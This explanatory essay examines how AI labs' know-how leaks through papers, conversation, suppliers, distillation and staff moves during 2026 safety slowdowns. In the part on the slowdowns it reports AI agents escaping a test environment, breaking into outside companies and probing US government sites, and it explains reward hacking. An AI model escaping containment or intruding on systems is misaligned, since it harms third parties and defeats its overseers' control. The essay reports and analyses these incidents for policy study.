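# How know-how, staff and research insights leak during a deliberate AI slowdown

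## What does an AI lab know that is not in its model weights?

A deliberate AI slowdown is a decision to reduce or stop work on more capable models. One company can impose it on itself, several companies can agree to it, or a government can order it. The usual reason is safety, because developers want time to test a system, secure it, or work out how to keep it under control. Rivals who carry on may catch up, and their speed depends partly on what they can learn from the company that slowed down. Some of what an AI company knows is in files that a security team can lock away. The rest is in researchers' heads, messages and code, in papers, and in the behaviour of products that anyone can buy.

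The leader is the developer or country that is ahead, and the follower is the one trying to catch up. If the follower is where the leader was eight months ago, the leader has a raw lead of eight months. Catch-up time is the number of months the follower needs to reach a leader that has stopped. It may be shorter than the raw lead because copying is usually quicker than discovering, or longer if the follower has far fewer chips. Diffusion is the spread of knowledge from the leader to others by any route, lawful or not.

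### Weights, and what goes into them

A language model's weights are a very large set of numbers learned in training. In the first long phase, pretraining, software has the model guess the next word in a piece of text, compares the guess with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next guess, repeating this across an enormous body of text. Later phases, together called post-training, turn the result into something people can use. Anyone who has the file of weights and the chips to run it can use the model. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) says that labs tend to store weights in data centres, though sometimes still on researchers' laptops.

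Model weights are the output of AI development. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, lists the inputs as computing power (compute), data and algorithms. Algorithms are the methods a lab uses to turn compute and data into a model. Better methods get more out of the same chips, so researchers speak of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods.

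Suppose a lab trains a model with 100 units of computing power. A year later, its researchers have found methods that reach the same performance with a third of the computing power, so 100 units now do the work of 300. If the lab has also bought chips and now has 500 units, its effective compute is 500 × 3 = 1,500. A rival with 500 units and last year's methods has an effective compute of 500. If that rival learns the new methods, its effective compute rises to 1,500 without buying more chips.

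The multipliers in this example are close to the real ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, across language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of 2^(12/8), or roughly 2.8 times, per year. Over a similar period, the compute used to train the largest models grew about fivefold a year. The efficiency figure stops in 2023, before the reasoning models described below. It also measures how much less compute a lab needs to repeat an earlier performance, which is not quite the same as how far a new method can improve the best model.

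### What counts as an algorithmic insight

The standard definition of an algorithmic insight, from the RAND study, is a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves the efficiency, performance, deployability or similar qualities of AI systems. A clever way of cleaning data counts, for example. The definition covers both the concept and its practical implementation. It excludes chips, raw datasets and model weights. It also excludes general knowledge that is already public, unless a company has built that knowledge into something proprietary.

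The study sorts insights by the stage at which a lab uses them:

- Pretraining and training-time insights change what a lab trains or how. They include the design of the model, the procedures that keep a long training run stable, and scaling laws, which predict how performance grows with compute, model size and data.
- Post-training insights improve a model that already exists, typically at low cost. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.
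- Inference and deployment insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable in use, for instance by storing its weights at lower precision or by giving it software tools.

Six properties determine how exposed an insight is. The first four in the table affect how easily it leaks, and the last two affect how much a rival would gain from it.

| Property | The question to ask | Less exposed | More exposed |
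|---|---|---|---|
| Size and complexity | How much is there to carry off? | A training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code | A trick that fits in a few spoken sentences |
| Access | Who needs it for their work? | A small research team | Engineers, IT staff and contractors across the company |
| Medium and location | Where does it exist? | One code repository | Code, slides, chat messages and memories at once |
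| Observability | Can outsiders infer it from the product? | A training trick that leaves no visible trace | The concept of a reasoning model |
| Transferability | Does it work elsewhere? | Only on one kind of model or chip | Across model families, chips and tasks |
| Shelf life | How long will it stay valuable? | Weeks | Years |

Bulkier insights are easier to guard, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's size and its value. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The mechanism is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Thiergart likewise considers algorithmic secrets much harder to secure than weights, because a secret may be only a couple of lines of code. These are expert judgements. The RAND team drew on twenty specialists and a targeted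 reading of the literature, and did not try to measure what the theft of any particular insight would cost.

Shelf life deserves more attention than the other properties during a pause. An insight loses its value when something better replaces it or someone else finds it independently. Even if a lab stopped every leak, its advantage in methods could still shrink as long as competent people elsewhere kept working on the same problems.

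### One method, five depths of knowledge

The same insight often exists in several forms at once. A training recipe can be code, an internal document and something its developers remember, and each form can leak separately. The forms can be ranked by how much work a rival would still have to do. Reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning, the method behind reasoning models, is a good example. Reinforcement learning trains a model by reward, and a chain of reasoning is the working it writes out before answering.

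1. Knowing that it works. This is the bare fact that a model trained this way solves problems its predecessors could not. No company can sell a reasoning model and keep this to itself. The fact looks thin, but it is worth a good deal, because a rival who knows that the method pays off can put its best people and many of its chips on it straight away.
2. The idea. Give the model problems whose answers a computer can check, in mathematics or programming, say. Let it write many attempts at each one. Reward the attempts that end in a correct answer, and adjust the weights so that working of that kind becomes more likely. A researcher can explain this over lunch.
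3. The recipe. Here come the choices that make the idea succeed: which problems, how many and how hard, how many attempts at each, how large the adjustments should be, and how to prevent reward hacking, in which the model collects the reward without doing the task, perhaps by exploiting a fault in the checker. Labs settle such questions by experiment, and the experiments use up chips and months.
4. The code. Some chips have to generate attempts while other machines check them and others again adjust the weights, all in step and for weeks at a time. Software that does this reliably takes a team a long time to write, and it is usually too big for anyone to memorise.
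5. The tacit skill. Someone has to look at a run on its third day and judge whether an odd curve means a fault or a passing wobble. Someone has to remember which promising variations failed last spring, and why. This is tacit know-how: people learn it by doing, can seldom write it down in full, and usually pass it on by working next to someone.

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, published its account of the method in January 2025. The account made the idea and much of the recipe public, but readers still had to write the code and acquire the skill. Security measures work best on the middle of the ladder, because a company can encrypt documents and code and log who opens them. It can't protect the first rung as well once a product is on sale, or the last, which belongs to people who may change jobs.

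### A stolen model and a stolen method

A thief who steals model weights can use them immediately, running the model or adapting it with a little further training, without doing any research. According to Thiergart, the thief can also remove the safety training that the developer added before release. A stolen insight gives the thief what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a "generative advantage", because the thief can apply it to one model after another on its own machines. An adversary that had learned of reinforcement learning from human feedback before its publication would not have gained a product, but it could have made every language model it trained from then on much more usable.

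In the earlier example, a method that doubles efficiency gives a rival with 500 units of computing power the equivalent of 1,000. If the rival owns 2,500 units a year later, the same method adds the equivalent of another 2,500, whereas a stolen weights file is no better than on the day of the theft. A stolen method is of little direct use without chips, data and good engineers, although its holder might sell it to someone better equipped.

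A pause makes stolen weights somewhat more useful relative to stolen methods. In ordinary competition, a stolen model soon becomes outdated because its owner trains a better one. If the leading lab has stopped training new models, a thief who takes the weights of its best model catches up with it, but still needs methods to get ahead. The two kinds of theft also overlap, since a thief can work out some of the techniques used to train a model from its weights. A follower can also learn from a model without stealing it, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

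### The slowdowns of 2026

A lab with a lead has room to pause alone. If its nearest follower would need six months to catch up, it can stop for three and still be in front, while a lab that is level with its rivals falls behind immediately. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to a situation in which each lab does better by carrying on whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed. OpenAI has made much the same argument about itself. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports the company's view that a lab holding back alone can lose ground, and that its own pause is hurting its competitive position. OpenAI has some reason to stress this because it wants common rules, but the argument does not depend on its motives.

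Governments reason in the same way. In September 2026 President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there. Condon (2026) reported the remark in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, alongside news of OpenAI's second halt in three months.

The first halt followed a security failure. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the company's response. It stopped running its frontier models on research machines wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then resumed this work in stages. It also paused reinforcement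 learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold after that, while smaller training runs went ahead. The second halt covered training and evaluation of the most capable models. Condon reported that it came hours after the company disclosed, on 25 September, that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites. The halt ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

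Between the disclosure and the announcement of the first pause, employees of several leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories, and a few days later Willison (2026) put their number at 1,324. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, but did not call for an immediate halt. They said no one would slow down alone because of the competitive pressure on each company and country.

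In June, Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-resourced labs in several countries stopped on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and argued for slowing down, though he called stopping AI development both infeasible and undesirable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that this falls far short of the proposed law. The company has also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that the rest of the company's research continues.

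The slowdowns that companies have imposed were partial and lasted only days or weeks. Researchers kept working through them and presumably kept learning things that a rival would like to know. If methods elsewhere went on improving at the pace RAND reports for 2012 to 2023, a follower's efficiency would rise by about 4 per cent during a two-week pause and by roughly 20 to 30 per cent during a wait of 60 to 90 days. It would nearly triple during a pause of a full year, and no leading lab has yet tried to hold on to its staff and secrets through a pause that long.

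## How does know-how leave a lab when the weights stay safe?

Weights are easier to guard because they are bulky. A model with a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, fills a few terabytes, and a lab can limit how quickly data leaves its data centres. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that labs could therefore make stealing their best weights cost more than recreating them. He shares Thiergart's view that algorithmic secrets are much harder to protect.

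Know-how can leave a lab lawfully when a follower reads the leader's papers, subscribes to its products or hires its staff. Other routes involve some form of break-in. Distillation breaches the leader's terms of service, whether or not a court would find it unlawful.

### What twenty experts thought

RAND's study lists 44 attack vectors, each a distinct technique for obtaining research insights without permission. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compiled the list from the literature, RAND's earlier work on model weights, and consultations with twenty specialists in security and AI research, ten at a May 2025 workshop and ten separately. Most of the vectors come from the work on weights. Six are new, and five of those depend on what people say, remember or leave in view: former employees, drawing information out of someone in conversation, external surveillance, internal surveillance, and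 reading a screen over somebody's shoulder. The sixth is tampering with training data so that a model reveals insights.

The experts answered yes or no to whether each of five classes of attacker could carry out each technique. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 5.

| Class | Roughly equivalent to | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some security training, for several days | Up to $1,000 |
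| 2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months, or an insider with less money but good access | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a state behind them, for a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists on a state's top-priority operation, for years | Up to $1 billion |

Techniques that target people scored high for all five classes of attacker, including the amateur with $1,000. So did several that exploit carelessness, such as exposed passwords and misconfigured systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that these methods succeed because of the defender's failures, so the attacker needs little skill. Throughout the workshop, the experts treated human intelligence, the gathering of information from and through people, as the most pressing threat.

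The scores show how many of twenty people thought an attack possible, not how often it happens or how much a thief learns from it. They also date from before AI agents began breaking into companies, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, so the technical routes have probably become easier since. The catalogue covers only what outsiders take without permission, so it leaves out everything a lab gives away on purpose.

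### Papers and open models

For about a decade, technology companies attracted academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. Google's paper on the transformer, which OpenAI and many others built on, dates from that period. The release of ChatGPT changed the incentives. Albergotti's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (2024) reported that the top companies were asking employees to keep their results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing altogether. Google had shared little about how its Gemini models worked, and OpenAI very little about its most advanced work. Meta was the exception at the time. Anthropic said it would publish all its safety research but hold back findings about capabilities. The big companies still published many papers, but Daniel Zhang of Stanford told Albergotti that these were less likely to reveal how the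 most advanced models work.

Followers have been more open. DeepSeek published much of its recipe for reasoning models, and Chinese labs have often released models as open weights, which anyone can download. Specialists can work out part of a model's design from the weights, and a technical report usually gives more detail. Each release reaches every other follower at once, whatever the leader is doing. This source may be shrinking too. In *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, Anthropic observes that Chinese labs now seem to keep their best models proprietary. Anthropic was arguing for tighter controls on chips and distillation, which gives it a reason to play down what Chinese labs share, although this observation does little to support its case.

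A lab that pauses can keep withholding its capability findings without added difficulty. Safety research is harder to withhold, because a lab that pauses for safety's sake will want to publish what it learns, and other labs need to read it to avoid the same dangers. But some safety methods also make models more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback came from a 2017 paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them working on safety, and it became a standard step in turning a raw model into a product. A reliable cure for reward hacking would be just as useful to a follower that was training reasoning models and cared nothing for safety. So a policy of publishing only safety work still lets some know-how out, and more if the paused lab moves people from capabilities to safety.

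### Talk

In conversation, researchers can reveal that something works, the idea behind it and a few of the most important details, though they rarely pass on code or tacit skill. They can also reveal what failed. Suppose a researcher mentions over dinner that her team spent the spring on a promising change to its training method and then dropped it. She probably doesn't feel that she has disclosed anything, but a listener from another lab who was about to try the same change has just saved weeks of work and a lot of compute.

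Employees let information slip in casual conversations, conference talks and social life, and technical controls do little to prevent it. RAND's experts worried more about these slips than about classic espionage equipment. Researchers also work at home, in shared offices and on trains, where anyone may overhear a call or see a screen. Some listeners deliberately steer a conversation towards what they want to know.

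A slowdown leaves these channels open and may well widen them. Researchers whose projects are on hold still go to conferences and have friends at other labs. A slowdown by agreement also requires rivals to talk to each other. People at several leading labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", and it is hard to see how they could discuss when to slow down without discussing what their models can do. A researcher who changes employer takes along far more know-how than they could convey in conversation.

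### Suppliers, cloud hosts and investors

AI labs depend on other companies for data centres, office software, training examples and money, and each supplier learns something about the lab's work. A cloud host may hold code and logs as well as weights. A contractor who writes or grades training examples can see which skills a lab is trying to teach, and may be doing the same job for a competitor. Investors hear about plans and progress, but seldom about methods.

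RAND's near-universal threats also included attacks through software suppliers. Most AI development relies on open-source components, and an attacker who tampers with one may reach many companies. The experts thought tampering with hardware was much harder for the two weakest classes of attacker, because it takes physical access or a connection with the manufacturer.

A case from October 2026 shows how much a lab's suppliers can expose. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes a test by Cathedral, a security start-up founded a few months earlier. Cathedral used AI agents to look for weaknesses in Anthropic's systems, which Anthropic invites outsiders to do. In under 12 hours, the agents found a way in through ordinary third-party software for sales, personnel and IT. By Cathedral's account, they reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts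 and Slack messages in which staff discussed Anthropic's advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed that the agents had entered a limited set of business systems but said they had not touched weights, source code or customers' conversations. It also said that its own monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic said Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and had turned to a supplier's only after giving up.

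Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the incident's implications for national security and did not disclose everything it had done, while Cathedral says that it kept its access to a minimum. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Washington Post. He thought the researchers had found a major problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Post's reporting.

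Nobody has published the Slack messages, so they may have contained a training secret or only chatter about a launch. The meeting transcripts seem to me more important for a lab that relies on guarding its weights, because transcription software turns conversations that used to go unrecorded into searchable files, often on a supplier's server.

Halting a training run does almost nothing to stop know-how from leaking, because payroll, sales, meetings and the software behind them all continue. Investors are also likely to ask more questions than usual. They will want to know how long the halt will last and what the lab has in reserve, and a reassuring answer will reveal something about its unreleased models.

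### What customers can learn

Competitors can buy access to a model and infer part of its design from its answers, response times and published test results.

Distillation takes more from a product than observation does. A follower sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to respond in the same way. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The follower's model picks up behaviour, such as a good way of fixing a bug or using a software tool. The follower doesn't get the leader's training recipe or code, but it does get good examples, which post-training needs and which are expensive to produce.

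In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, mostly about coding and tool use, and more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI. DeepSeek had about 150,000, or 1 per cent, and concentrated on reasoning.

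In September, three US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, issued a joint advisory on distillation. It accused the three companies Anthropic had already accused, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these six companies have extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) since at least late 2024, partly through cloud providers and resellers that hide who the customer is. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, but the quantities suggest a narrower role. Pretraining a large model takes trillions of tokens, so billions could not replace that stage, though they could do a lot for post-training.

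OpenAI withholds its models' chains of reasoning from customers because they would help others reproduce the models' abilities. On 30 September, it reported in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that a group had been getting a model to reproduce this hidden reasoning, starting in the first week of July. The group did not break OpenAI's encryption or gain direct access to stored conversations. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI, but Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence for this link.

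It is unclear how much followers gain from distillation. Writing soon after the release of GPT-4.5 in early 2025, Brundage thought that people sometimes overstated the effect. Brundage had seen no conclusive proof that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's o1 to make its own reasoning model, R1, which still trailed OpenAI's best models on various tests. The agencies now say that DeepSeek did use distillation in training R1, and that the practice makes development significantly faster and cheaper. That doesn't settle how much of R1's quality came from copying rather than DeepSeek's own research. The accusers also have an interest in the matter, since they are American companies that compete with the accused and a government that wants to stay ahead of China. Anthropic, OpenAI and the agencies have all named Moonshot AI, which lends that accusation some support, though the agencies may have relied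 on the companies' data.

Labs can close fraudulent accounts, but Brundage points out that a defence that stops determined copying tends to make the product worse for everyone else. A follower can also buy other people's conversations with the leader's model instead of querying it directly. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this much harder to stop than direct campaigns, which are comparatively simple to stop.

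This is probably the route that a pause helps most. Like stolen weights, a copy keeps its value longer once the leader stops releasing better models, and the follower has more time to collect answers. OpenAI published its account of the campaign a day before its second halt ended. A lab could close the route completely by withdrawing its products, but it would lose the income that pays for its research.

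However, outsiders can distill a model only if they can query it, so a lab that halts with a stronger model still unreleased protects that model from distillation for as long as it holds it back. OpenAI's first halt delayed work on models it was about to release, which also delayed when outsiders could start distilling them.

### A recorder behind the television

Prosecutors have charged an OpenAI engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the company found an audio recorder on 30 September, concealed in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The company then put a camera in the room, and the FBI says it filmed the engineer coming in and checking behind the television. OpenAI has dismissed the engineer. The charge remains an allegation,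 and prosecutors have not said what the recordings might have been for. OpenAI says it has no indication that the engineer improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

Executives used the room, and the recorder had been there since about 28 September, according to *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the Justice Department's announcement. Those two days fell within OpenAI's second halt. Executives were presumably discussing the halt that week, including when to end it. OpenAI found that the device's contents were encrypted, and what the device recorded, if anything, is not public.

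A recorder in an executive meeting room would mostly pick up plans, such as which projects are getting more chips, how good the next model is, and when it will be ready. A recorder in a room where researchers work through a problem together might pick up a good part of a recipe. A halt makes the plans more valuable, because a follower that learns the leader's restart date knows how long it has to catch up.

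### The outsiders a paused lab invites in

A lab that stops for safety reasons usually wants outsiders to check its work. Evaluators who test a model before release learn what it can do and where it fails. To judge its safeguards, they may also need to know how the lab trained it. Shared safety checks, like those OpenAI has proposed, would give more organisations this access. If several labs or countries agreed to stop, each would also want evidence that the others had done so, and the most convincing evidence comes from seeing what a rival's chips are doing. Confidentiality agreements help, but each of these checks gives more people access to sensitive information.

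AI systems inside the lab can also spread restricted information. For example, a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may show an employee material meant only for another team. Staff will keep using such assistants during a halt.

A lab that pauses large training runs could restrict access to its training code and logs, since fewer people would need them. But smaller runs and other research continued during the slowdowns of 2026, so many of the people who would have lost access presumably still needed it.

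## What do researchers carry with them when they change employer?

Much of what departing researchers take with them is tacit know-how. Sociologists gathered the classic evidence on how it spreads by asking physicists and engineers how they had learned to make difficult things work.

### The laser nobody could build from a paper

Early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure (TEA) laser. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could make another in a few days. Other laboratories wanted one, and they soon had published articles to work from.

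Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the skill of building a TEA laser spread between laboratories. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built or were trying to build one, and he interviewed people at each of them and at the North American laboratories they had learned from. Nobody he spoke to had got a laser working from written sources alone, even counting unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned people with a working laser, or had taken on someone who knew how to build one. Of the twelve main links through which knowledge passed between laboratories, four were long-term moves of staff.

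Some scientists held details back on purpose. One of the Canadians said that an article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Others left things out because they didn't know they mattered. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives the example of a heavy capacitor. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the top electrode, while people working from a circuit diagram put it on the bench. Both placements matched the diagram, but on the bench the wire to the electrode was too long, and its inductance, which resists sudden changes in current, was too high for the laser to work.

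Written instructions could also make the job look harder than it was. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and implied that they had to be machined very precisely. Another laboratory found them impossible to make. A third filed them roughly to shape using templates, an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both methods worked.

Laboratories often failed to get a laser working after a first visit and had to go back or telephone. One group gave up on a laser that looked to them like an exact copy of a working one. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, describes how Western physicists took twenty years to repeat Russian measurements on sapphire, partly because they lacked tacit knowledge.

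A follower with a leader's training documents is in roughly the position of the physicists with the circuit diagram. Someone who worked on the training can tell the follower which instructions matter, which it can ignore, and what to try when the run goes wrong, so a departing researcher is more useful than a document. The comparison is weaker for code, because a copied program will do exactly what the original did if it runs on the same machines. But a follower usually has different chips and different data, and adapting the code takes people who understand why its authors wrote it as they did.

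### Forgetting how to build a bomb

If a skill exists only in people, it can disappear with them. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if nuclear weapons design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, anyone who later wanted a bomb would have to reinvent much of it.

Part of the evidence is how slowly states copied one another's nuclear weapons. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb the Americans were about to test. MacKenzie and Spinardi write in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Soviet designers set out only to copy it, yet took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, Pakistan reportedly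 received a complete, tested design from China and still needed several years to master part of it. Iraq bought much of the equipment it wanted but was short of skilled people.

Britain's atomic bomb programme suggests that a few experienced recruits are not enough to reproduce earlier work quickly. Several British scientists had worked on the American bomb, yet Britain's attempt to copy it took longer than the original project. The problems were so varied that solving them took a large organisation, and the few veterans had only part of the knowledge it needed.

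MacKenzie cautions that nobody can say how long the design of a bomb alone would have taken, because nearly every country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium. The American designers he and Spinardi interviewed had a reason to stress experience and judgement, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests. Knowing that a bomb was possible helped every later programme. Tacit knowledge also seems to have mattered less for hydrogen bombs. Of the four countries known to have moved from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb after the United States, three did it faster than the Americans had. By analogy, a follower that already trains large AI models should need less from a researcher who joins it than a company that has never trained one would.

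The argument about lost skill also applies to a lab that pauses. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that a nuclear test ban alone could cause knowledge to be lost, even if the weapons designers kept their jobs. A test ban is a closer parallel to an AI slowdown than disarmament, because a paused lab would probably stop its largest training runs and carry on with smaller experiments. Its staff would get no practice at work that exists only at full scale, such as keeping a run going for weeks across a huge number of chips.

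Nuclear weapons skills eroded over decades, but the AI halts of 2026 lasted days or weeks, too short for anyone to forget much. In a pause of a year or more, departures would probably do more damage than forgetting. In the mid-1990s the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced nuclear weapons designers. If a lab relies on a similarly small group for its largest runs, each resignation weakens the lab as well as helping a rival. Managers could use the pause to write down what those people know, but someone could steal the documents.

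Automation may move some of this know-how from people to software. MacKenzie describes how skills that bomb designers once had to learn by hand ended up in machines and computer programs that anyone could buy. AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and the more they succeed, the more of their know-how will be in software. That know-how will stay when employees leave, but a thief could copy all of it. The companies still compete fiercely for people. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, the most sought-after researchers bring judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments, and the ability to recruit others.

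### Meta hires a team

Meta's 2025 recruitment drive is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on how much such people are worth. In April, Meta released Llama 4, which reviewers widely regarded as a failure. In June it set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and began hiring from its rivals, reportedly offering some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars. Keenable's *Meta's 2025 raid on OpenAI gave way to a 2026 scramble* (2026), an automatic compilation of press reports, lists eight researchers who moved from OpenAI to Meta in June, including Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren. In a memo introducing the recruits, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, credited several of them with work on OpenAI's reasoning models.

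Meta released Muse Spark, the new unit's first model and the company's first reasoning model, on 8 April 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta had spent the previous nine months rebuilding its methods and software from scratch. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Muse Spark scored 89.5 per cent, against 94.3 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 92.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 92.7 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It beat all three on a difficult health benchmark. Meta acknowledged that it trailed in coding and in long tasks that a model carries out by itself.

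Meta also said that the new methods matched the abilities of Llama 4 Maverick, released a year earlier, with less than a tenth of the computing power. The usual efficiency gain for language models between 2012 and 2023 was about 2.8-fold a year, according to the research group Epoch AI. Meta had fallen behind, so it could adopt several years' worth of other people's improvements at once. One would expect such a jump if know-how had arrived from outside, but the jump does not show whether that know-how came with the recruits or from published work.

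These are Meta's own figures, and the company had earlier admitted to boosting Llama 4's scores with specially tuned versions that the public never got. By July, Meta had closed more of the gap. Weiss (2026) reports in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* that version 1.1 beat Google's latest Gemini and some older OpenAI and Anthropic models on Meta's tests of coding and reasoning. It was still behind those two companies' newest models on a coding leaderboard.

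The hiring was one of several changes at Meta. The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) puts the company's planned capital spending for 2026 at $115 to $135 billion. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of Meta's AI work. It broke up the team behind Llama and cut about 600 jobs in research and infrastructure. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, left in November 2025, so Meta was losing experience while it hired.

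Other companies offer a rough comparison for how Meta might have done without its recruits. DeepSeek had published much of its method for building reasoning models five months before Meta's hiring drive. Fortune (2026) observes that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI built models competitive with those of the three leading American labs without drawing on the same pool of talent. A capable follower can therefore get close to the leaders without hiring their staff, though the Chinese labs may have had help from distillation. The Meta case is better evidence of how quickly a company can catch up. Even with some of the industry's most expensive researchers and enormous amounts of money, Meta needed about nine months to produce a competitive model, and more than a year after the drive began it had not caught up with the leaders in coding.

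### Two companies that started with OpenAI's people

Thinking Machines Lab started with experienced researchers but far less money than Meta. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded it with a group that included several OpenAI researchers, and raised about $2 billion in July 2025. By April 2026, The Next Web counted five members of the founding group at Meta, three back at OpenAI and one at Elon Musk's xAI. Lilian Weng, another co-founder, resigned in July and was reportedly returning to OpenAI as well, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*.

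That same month, Thinking Machines released Inkling, a large open-weight model, and conceded that it was not the best available. Although the company had started with people who knew how OpenAI worked, it did not reach the frontier. But it kept losing those people, and its budget was a tiny fraction of what its rivals could spend on chips, so this case does not show how far experience alone would have taken the company.

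Anthropic reached the frontier. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that its founders started the company in 2021, after two to four years at OpenAI. Several of them had worked on GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI described in 2020, and on the scaling laws that guided it. OpenAI had published both pieces of research, so any competitor could read them, but the founders also had practical experience, much of it gained together. Axios points out that research depends on trust and long-standing teams, which a company that hires people one at a time has to rebuild.

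Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, released its first Claude model in March 2023, about two years after its founding, and its models are now among the strongest on the market. Know-how does not fully explain this, since Anthropic also raised billions of dollars for chips, and it may not be a typical case, since it is famous because it succeeded. Several groups have since left Google DeepMind to found companies, including one led by David Silver, who pioneered the reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, but most of these companies are too young to judge. Losing Anthropic's founders did not cripple OpenAI, which released ChatGPT in November 2022, months before Anthropic had a product. Researchers who leave take their knowledge with them, but their former employer keeps it too if enough of their colleagues remain.

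### How often researchers moved

The best public figures on recent moves come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten AI companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports how many people each lab hired for every one who left. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. Google DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the spring of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Most of the people who left DeepMind in the past year went to three direct competitors: 25 per cent to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI.

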